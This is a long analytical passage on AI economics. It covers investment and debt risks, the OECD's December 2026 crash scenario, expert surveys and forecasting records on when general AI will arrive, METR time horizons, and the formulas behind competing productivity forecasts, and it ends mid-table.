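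Debt makes the problem more serious, because lenders can demand repayment on a fixed date and shareholders can't. Dagens PS's *Se upp i globalfonderna* (2026) reports record issues of corporate bonds linked to the AI build-out. It also reports that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, warned on 30 November that debt-financed expansion had raised risks to financial stability. According to Al Bayan's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026), the OECD found that insurance against default costs more on the debt of large American AI firms than on that of other borrowers with investment-grade ratings. Lenders evidently see these firms as riskier than their ratings suggest, though the higher premium doesn't mean they expect them to fail.

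### The OECD's crash scenario

The OECD's Economic Outlook of December 2026 simulates how a market fall could affect the world economy. The simulation combines three shocks, although news reports often described it as an AI crash. TASS's *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2%* (2026) quotes the document as assuming "persistently high energy prices," a further correction in global share prices, and higher risk premia. A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding something risky, so when it rises, companies pay more to raise money.

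| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Global growth in the OECD's main forecast | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Effect of the three shocks together | about −0.7 points | about −0.6 points |
| Growth if all three happen | about 2.6% | about 2.7% |

By the end of 2028, the world economy would be about 1.3% smaller than in the main forecast, which assumes that heavy AI investment continues and that the effects of the Middle East conflict gradually fade. This would be a marked slowdown but not a global recession. The published totals don't show how much of the slowdown comes from energy.

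The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, told the Guardian that the scenario wasn't a prediction for the next year, as Common Dreams notes. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called further disruption to energy supplies the most immediate risk, according to the Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OECD Nudges Up 2026 Global Growth To 2.9% On AI Surge* (2026) describes a similar estimate from September that included severe weather and disappointing returns on AI. That estimate also lowered growth in 2027 by 0.7 points and raised inflation by 1.1 points.

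Falling share prices affect the rest of the economy partly by reducing household spending. *I. Progress and peril*, a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' 2026 annual report, says that rising share values, led by technology and AI companies, had supported consumption. If American households instead lost $10 trillion of share wealth and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less, or about 1% of American GDP. When the OECD modelled an energy shock earlier in 2026, it likewise assumed that investors would demand higher premia, share prices would fall and private demand would weaken as a result.

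The OECD also warns that if returns come slowly and investors suddenly mark down AI companies, those companies could struggle to refinance their debts, and some could default. The trouble could then spread "to leveraged investors, private credit and banks." Common Dreams quotes this phrase from the report, while The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) attributes it to Scarpetta. The damage would depend on how much these lenders have at stake, and the OECD says many of the links are opaque.

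The same report also gives a reason for optimism. The OECD thinks wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At those rates, AI would take between two and seven years to make up for a lasting 1.3% loss of output.

### Railways and dot-coms

Investors have lost fortunes on technologies that went on to succeed. British investors rushed to buy railway shares in the 1840s, but prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 1850. Many people had paid only a deposit on their shares, and the railway directors could demand the rest as construction went on. The directors kept demanding payment while prices fell, so some investors had to sell whatever they could to raise the money. AI companies that have promised to buy computing power for years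 ahead are in a somewhat similar position.

But Britain's railway network grew from about 2,000 miles of line before the boom to about 6,000 in 1850, and passengers could use it whether or not the original shareholders had made money.

In the dot-com crash, too, share prices collapsed while use of the technology kept growing. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Pew Research Center surveys found that about half of American adults used the internet in 2000 and about two-thirds in 2005. American productivity also grew quickly until about 2004. Telephone companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and after several of them went bankrupt, others bought the cables cheaply and used them for the following decade's video services.

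Cisco sold much of the equipment that ran the internet. Its shares peaked in 2000 and did not regain that level until December 2025, although the company was profitable for most of those 25 years.

The comparison is less comforting for AI because rails and cables last for decades, while AI chips go out of date in a few years. Someone who bought a failed data centre cheaply in 2029 would get a useful building and grid connection, but ageing chips. American digital investment is also well above its dot-com peak as a share of GDP, according to the OECD.

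### Predictions that have come due

Marcus, Cahn and Aschenbrenner published claims in 2024 that can now be checked against events, and in December 2025 the OECD made a forecast for 2026.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, August 2024: the collapse of the bubble may be imminent | No collapse in 2024 or 2025; shares unsettled in late 2026 |
| Marcus, November 2024: language models have reached diminishing returns | Partly right about larger models alone, wrong about AI progress |
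| Cahn, June 2024: revenue is far below what the spending requires | Still true, though revenue has grown enormously |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: OpenAI at a run rate of about $10 billion by early 2025 | A few months late |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: a big technology company at $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each well short on reported figures |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Too low |
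| OECD, December 2025: global growth of 2.9% in 2026, with an AI-led market fall as a risk | Growth now forecast at 3.2%; no general crash |

Marcus made his claim about diminishing returns when several news organisations were reporting that the leading laboratories had got less than they hoped from their newest, largest models. GPT-4.5, a bigger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many users for its price. But developers had already begun to improve models another way, with the first thinking models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best models improved about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Marcus has since claimed some credit because the newer systems also run ordinary computer code, which is close to the mixture he recommended. That is a reasonable point about methods, but progress did not slow as he had forecast,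 and an investor would have acted on the forecast.

Aschenbrenner reached his $100 billion forecast by simply extrapolating OpenAI's revenue, which had been doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. In 2025 it rose a little more than threefold. That small difference compounds quickly, but his forecast was still much closer than a prediction of imminent collapse. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had just passed $100 billion a year in revenue, if the press reports are right.

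His forecast of investment was too low. He expected the entire industry to spend about $500 billion in 2026, but four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion. So revenue arrived somewhat later than one of the most optimistic forecasters expected, while spending was well above his forecast. Though he rejects the bubble view, this is probably the best single piece of evidence for it.

The OECD was too pessimistic about US growth. Business Standard's *Tariffs, AI boom could test global growth's resilience, OECD says* (2025) reports that the OECD forecast 1.7% for 2026. It now expects 2.5%, partly because AI investment was so strong. Its warning about a correction is harder to judge because it gave no date. Lianhe Zaobao's *OECD警告通胀与AI投资风险可破坏全球经济复苏* (2026) describes several recent bouts of turbulence in world markets over circular investment and capital spending, but these fall well short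 of the crash of 2000. A warning without a date can't be proved wrong, so people who forecast a crash should get less credit if they don't say when.

### What a crash would change

A crash would make AI harder to adopt. Developers that now sell some services below cost would have to raise prices or limit use. Companies would postpone new data centres, and businesses short of money would cut the retraining and reorganisation needed to make AI useful. The Straits Times adds that even without a crash, higher interest rates could slow the AI rollout by making investment more expensive.

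Some forces would push in the other direction. Bankrupt owners would sell computing capacity cheaply, as the telephone companies did with their cables. Existing models would still work, and anyone could still run the open-weight ones. A hospital halfway through a five-year reorganisation might lose its supplier but would keep most of what it had learned. Adoption would most likely be delayed by a few years, and the development of new models by longer, because training depends much more on new investment than ordinary use does.

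A slump would be a serious setback for the near-term view, because the laboratories can't yet pay for their research chips from revenue alone, and American laboratories rely heavily on private investors. A government that financed its country's laboratories through a slump could gain ground on a rival that didn't, although China's exporters would also suffer if demand for AI equipment collapsed.

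CNAS raises a different concern, that a single AI provider might become too big to fail. A crash could make this more likely by bankrupting weaker companies and leaving their customers to one or two survivors. If the armed forces depended on one of the survivors, the government could hardly threaten to let it fail, and would have less power to impose safety rules on it. CNAS also worries about developers that earn money by using their best models internally, where outsiders can't easily see the risks. A developer that had lost many paying customers would have more reason to try this.

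None of this would take existing capabilities away from attackers. Criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded, while the firms they targeted might be cutting security budgets to get through the recession. Scarpetta warned in December that improving AI models could make cyberattacks more sophisticated, and that an attack on a small bank or firm could spread to others.

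## When general AI will arrive: expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

When general AI arrives will partly determine whether today's data centres pay for themselves and how much a government should fear a rival's breakthrough. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098. They come from different kinds of people, who were also answering different questions.

### What security practitioners expect

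The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people who have worked in national security, because their beliefs about AI shape policy whether or not those beliefs are right. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 111 of the 350 people IST invited completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and their median service was ten years.

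IST asked respondents when "AGI-like" systems would emerge, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The median 50% answer was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected such systems by 2035. The median date for the further step to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents thought it would never happen.

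Respondents disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would appear before general AI arrives, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. A government that plans to wait for clear signs before it acts is therefore relying on signs that many of its own specialists doubt will appear.

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and referrals from other respondents, so the survey probably reached more people who already took AI seriously than a random sample would have. All the respondents were based in the United States. IST's partner and funder for the survey was the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its funders don't determine its conclusions. Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a date for a 10% chance that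 was later than their date for a 50% chance. IST kept their 50% dates, so the median of 2032 is more reliable than the range around it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their survey's dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Two of the survey's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, but the comparison leaves out that institute's expert panel, which gave a median of 2050 in the same spring.

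### Other groups, other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for general AI under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as paying a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047.

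AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it received 1,580 usable responses after writing to almost 20,000 addresses. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2098. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine would count even if nobody used it.

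Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The first is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can converse well enough to pass for a person, do well on a school mathematics exam and some language puzzles, and learn an old Atari game. The second is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder conversation test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, write code, and control a robot that assembles a model car. In July 2026, the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

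The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's date for it as 2028. An automated coder could exist well before general AI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 forecasters that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In that survey, 22.3% thought general AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median at around 2029.

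| Who answered | Date asked | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security practitioners (IST) | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | None | 2032 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals, at up to five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
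| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Science continues without major disruption | 2098 |
| AI Digest's forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | None reported | 2030 |
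| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, all on a computer | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can take over an AI company's coding | None reported | 2028 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None reported | About 2029 |

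AI Impacts' results best show how much wording matters. It surveyed one group of researchers in one month and got dates 56 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Researchers who considered both questions together would therefore have to change at least one of the dates. Portfolio reports that the team behind the survey isn't sure why the gap is so large.

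Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The AI Digest's forecasters answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' researchers at about the same time, but their median was 12 years earlier. Most of the AI Digest group were early in their careers and had come to the survey through a newsletter or social media. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the definition as covering only cognitive tasks, which would be easier to achieve.

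The condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's question makes its date look earlier than it is. The median of 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To get the overall chance for any year t in this century, multiply:

P(AGI by t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by t, if it arrives before 2100)

The panel's conditional estimates were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chances by those years are 20%, 40% and 60%, passing 50% in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. They suggest that the gap between the panel and IST's practitioners is about 25 years, not the 18 implied by the conditional estimates.

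Panelists also had to predict when other panelists would agree that general AI exists, and that agreement may take a while. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after critics pointed out that forecasting what panelists will say differs from forecasting the event.

### Time horizons and the argument for early dates

Forecasters who expect general AI soon often cite METR's time horizons. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

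P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P(t) is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model may need much less time than the person.

AI models' time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates of the doubling time, including the UK AI Security Institute's, are about four months. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows when horizons would reach a working month and a working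 year if they started at 16 hours in April 2026 and kept doubling at each rate.

| Doubling time | 160 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Four months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

An AI that could complete a year-long project could do much of what an AI researcher does, so even the slowest of these trends can support a date near 2030. But METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, have clear goals and easily checked results, so a model could reach a one-year horizon on them and still not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

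The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Few of them take a person that long, so once a model completes almost all the shorter ones, a handful of successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. The estimates also depend on METR's statistical assumptions, and a correction in March 2026 cut recent models' values by up to 20%.

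### Half the time or four times in five

An employer has limited use for a model that fails half the time, so METR also publishes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For Mythos Preview that was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, these two figures imply that β is about 0.84, and the curve gives horizons for other success rates.

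| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 95% | About 30 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and failures on very short tasks may have other causes. These rows still show why a model that impresses testers can frustrate an employer, and they support Kannegieter's point about reliability.

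Requiring higher reliability probably delays the date less than one might expect. If horizons double every four months and β stays the same, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after it. Such delays are serious for a company planning next year's budget, but small compared with the decades that separate the survey results.

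The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected much slower progress than the trend implies. Their median forecast for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, while superforecasters' was 2028. At the UK institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, Mythos Preview's successors would go from 3.1-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in about six months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have to start almost immediately for their forecast to be right.

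### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general AI in 2050, but many people who made such forecasts also made predictions whose outcomes are now known. The AI Digest's forecasters did well at predicting results on tests of AI ability. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results Epoch AI reported.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
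| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

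The one test on which they were too optimistic, SWE-bench Verified, was faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%. Models can sometimes pass a bad test by luck, or because they saw the answer in training, so 84% isn't a strict ceiling.

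These forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI explains that many of them underestimated how much a model could help a novice.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The two groups disagree mostly about what high scores lead to, so someone can predict next year's scores accurately and still be wrong by decades about when general AI will arrive.

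Forecasters who were less enthusiastic about AI made larger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview had almost reached that level before the survey closed.

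The largest misses may be in mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later found more optimism, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the proof had passed several independent technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not accepted it. If either result survives review, the median forecast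 in the AI Impacts survey was almost thirty years too late.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was unusually easy to check because it gave dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that general AI could well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion. But he also lists his own misses, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

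The scenario starts in April 2025 and has Agent-4, its superhuman AI researcher, arriving 29 months later, in September 2027. At 90% of that speed, Agent-4 would arrive after about 32 months, in December 2027, and at 70%, after about 41 months, in September 2028. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

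This is a good record for a scenario that many readers considered far-fetched. But the period up to autumn 2026 covers only the part of the scenario in which AI helps human researchers. The tenfold acceleration comes in 2027, and a correct forecast of steady progress in 2026 is only weak evidence that it will happen. *AI 2027* also described the course of events its authors thought single most likely. Their median dates, which allowed for delays, were later.

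### Do the errors run in one direction?

Todd thinks almost everyone expected AI to advance too slowly, except the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months happened in six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the institute's own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

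A different set of predictions gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims, and by September 2026 it had settled five of them. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal. It counted four as misses:

- Hinton's claim about radiologists
- Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025
- Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by then
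- Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

All four were too optimistic. Five claims are too few to support a general conclusion, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be extreme.

The two records are compatible because they mostly cover different things. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how soon it would replace a profession or surpass everyone at everything. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as observing that models become impressive at the pace optimists predict and useful at the pace pessimists predict. Revenue is an exception, since even very optimistic forecasters expected only about half of what AI companies earned.

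It is hard to know whether to move forecasts of general AI earlier or later, because the likely error depends on the definition. Metaculus's definitions are lists of tests, and the record suggests that forecast dates for passing tests may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercial product that beats excellent professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, which is closer to the kind of claim that people have made too early.

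The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Most of the benchmark misses come from 2025 and 2026, and many occurred because few forecasters knew whether the faster progress that came with thinking models would last. Over a longer period, experts have also badly overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

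### Dates that keep moving

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2030, though the trend may not continue. Repeated changes in the same direction suggest that researchers have been adjusting too slowly, because forecasters who expect to name an earlier date next year should already be naming it.

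80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have changed their views only a little. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity, their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

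Leaders of AI laboratories have shortened their forecasts faster. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected general AI in five to ten years when he spoke in December 2025, and in two to three years by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. His standard for general AI is high, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

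His co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of general AI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the mathematical results of November 2026, Inc. Russia reports. Legg has defined general AI as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking most people can do, a lower standard than Hassabis's, so the two men could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions every autumn in his *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. He judged two of the previous year's predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. The October 2026 edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027", which will be hard to grade because, as Lee points out, it doesn't define AGI. More than a fifth of the researchers Cybernews surveyed would say AGI has already arrived, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would expect it to take another quarter of a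 century.

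## Why forecasts of economic growth differ so widely

Even if forecasters agreed on when general AI will arrive, they could still disagree about how much it will add to economic output. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts that economists, banks and research groups published between 2023 and 2025. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points. At the high end, the world economy grows by 30% a year by 2035 in a model from Epoch AI, though the model's lead author says he doesn't expect growth that fast over the next ten years.

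The forecasts differ partly because they use different measures. Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), Goldman Sachs forecasts output per worker, and Epoch AI forecasts total output. Firms usually add equipment when a technology makes them more productive, so output per worker rises by more than TFP, about 1.5 times as much in the long run according to the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The figures also cover different periods, some one year and others ten. Acemoglu's figure of about 0.7% is the total for a decade, so comparing it with another forecast's growth for a single year understates the ratio between them tenfold.

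### One formula, very different answers

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel all use the same formula, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out with each forecaster's numbers:

TFP gain ≈ exposed share × share in use × cost saving × labour share

- The exposed share is the part of the economy's work, weighted by its value, that AI could do or help with.
- The share in use is the part of that exposed work for which people actually use AI by the end of the forecast.
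- The cost saving is how much AI cuts the labour cost of that work.
- The labour share is the part of total costs that goes to workers. It turns a saving on wages into a saving on everything.

The reasoning is that a 10% saving on something that makes up 1% of the economy's costs raises overall productivity by about 0.1%.

Acemoglu and Aghion, who have both won the Nobel prize in economics, agree on the theory here but disagree about the numbers to put into it. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%, about ten times as much.

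*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios of the American economy in 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and its authors work with or for Anthropic. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which they say are not predictions.

| | Exposed share | Share in use | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain | Gain per year |
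|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in six years | 0.1 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% in six years | 0.5 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% in six years | 2.2 points |

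Korinek and colleagues express the cost saving in logarithms, and their figures correspond to reductions of 26%, 36% and 55%. They also define AI use a little differently. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel ask which kinds of task firms can profitably automate, while Korinek and colleagues count each time a task is done. For example, AI might review 40% of contracts and people the other 60%.

### How much of the gap comes from adoption

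The next table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input replaced | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed share, from 20% to 60% | 1.99% |
| Share in use, from 23% to 50% | 1.44% |
| Cost saving, from 27% to 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour share, from 53.5% to 57% | 0.71% |
| All four | 6.8% |

Replacing Acemoglu's adoption assumption with Aghion and Bunel's would roughly double his forecast. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the fairest way to divide up the tenfold gap between the forecasts is with logarithms. By that measure, the exposed share accounts for 47% of the gap, adoption for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labour share for 3%. If both forecasts assumed the same adoption, Aghion and Bunel's would still be almost five times Acemoglu's.

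Adoption matters slightly more in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The gain in the extreme scenario is 20 times the gain in the modest one. Adoption accounts for 37% of that difference, more than any other input.

The evidence behind these inputs is thin. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel all drew on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks a language model could speed up by half or more. Aghion and Bunel's higher figure includes tasks that need extra software built around the model. Acemoglu took his 23% for adoption from a study of computer vision, not language models. According to Cunningham's summaries, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States use the same 23%. Both forecasts are also low, at 0.2 and 0.15 percentage points a year, but their agreement with Acemoglu is weaker evidence than it looks because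 they share his adoption figure.

Acemoglu thinks even his own total may be too high, because early studies mostly measured AI on easy tasks. Shenk (2026) explains in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that an easy task, such as transcribing audio, has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Diagnosing a cough is hard because the answer depends on context and the doctor may not learn for some time whether the diagnosis was right. Acemoglu argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what people do on average. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps climbing. Models' growing time horizons support Korinek's view, but they have been measured mostly on tasks that are easy to check.

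### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. Someone applying it to electricity in 1900 would have counted cheaper power for existing machines but not refrigerators or radio. The Penn Wharton forecast explicitly excludes new products and improvements in quality, which could make the true benefit much larger. The formula can also overstate the benefit, because it would count a saving on every extra motion in a lawsuit even if neither side gained from it.

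The other large omission is faster research. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated in 2023 that if AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive, and their work made up 60% of the economy, output would rise by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%, a one-time gain that they spread over ten years. They also assumed that more productive scientists and engineers would permanently raise annual growth by one percentage point. With both effects, output nearly doubled over 20 years, compared with a rise of 33% without AI.

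Korinek and colleagues include research in their full model, but it makes little difference. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so in the extreme scenario, where GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, the research budget is also 32% higher. Research has diminishing returns, so even a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and most of that would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.6% higher.

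This small effect follows partly from how the authors built their model. In it, better research makes people more productive but doesn't improve AI. Any gain from AI improving itself has to be included at the start, as a higher assumption about exposure or cost savings. The authors accept that their research effect is probably a lower bound. The model therefore provides no evidence for or against the view that AI research will accelerate.

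### Jobs, wages and profits in 2030

The formula gives the size of the gain but not who receives it. The full model addresses this by separating cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, from everyone else. Cognitive workers make up 62% of employment, and in the model AI affects only their tasks.

When AI takes over a task completely, the pay for that task goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers, however small the saving. Suppose a firm pays $100 for a worker to check an invoice, and AI can do it for $95. The economy gains $5, but workers lose $100 in pay until they find other work, so labour's share of income falls. New kinds of work can offset some of the loss. For every four tasks that AI automates, two new tasks for people appear in the modest scenario, one in the substantial scenario, and none in the extreme scenario.

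Displaced workers then have to look for jobs, mostly outside their old occupations, and retraining from accountant to electrician, for example, takes more than a month. The model assumes that a search outside one's own group is normally only 17% as effective as a search within it. This falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because many people would be looking at once. Wages in the cognitive group also fall slowly, so employers lay people off instead of keeping everyone at lower pay.

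| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
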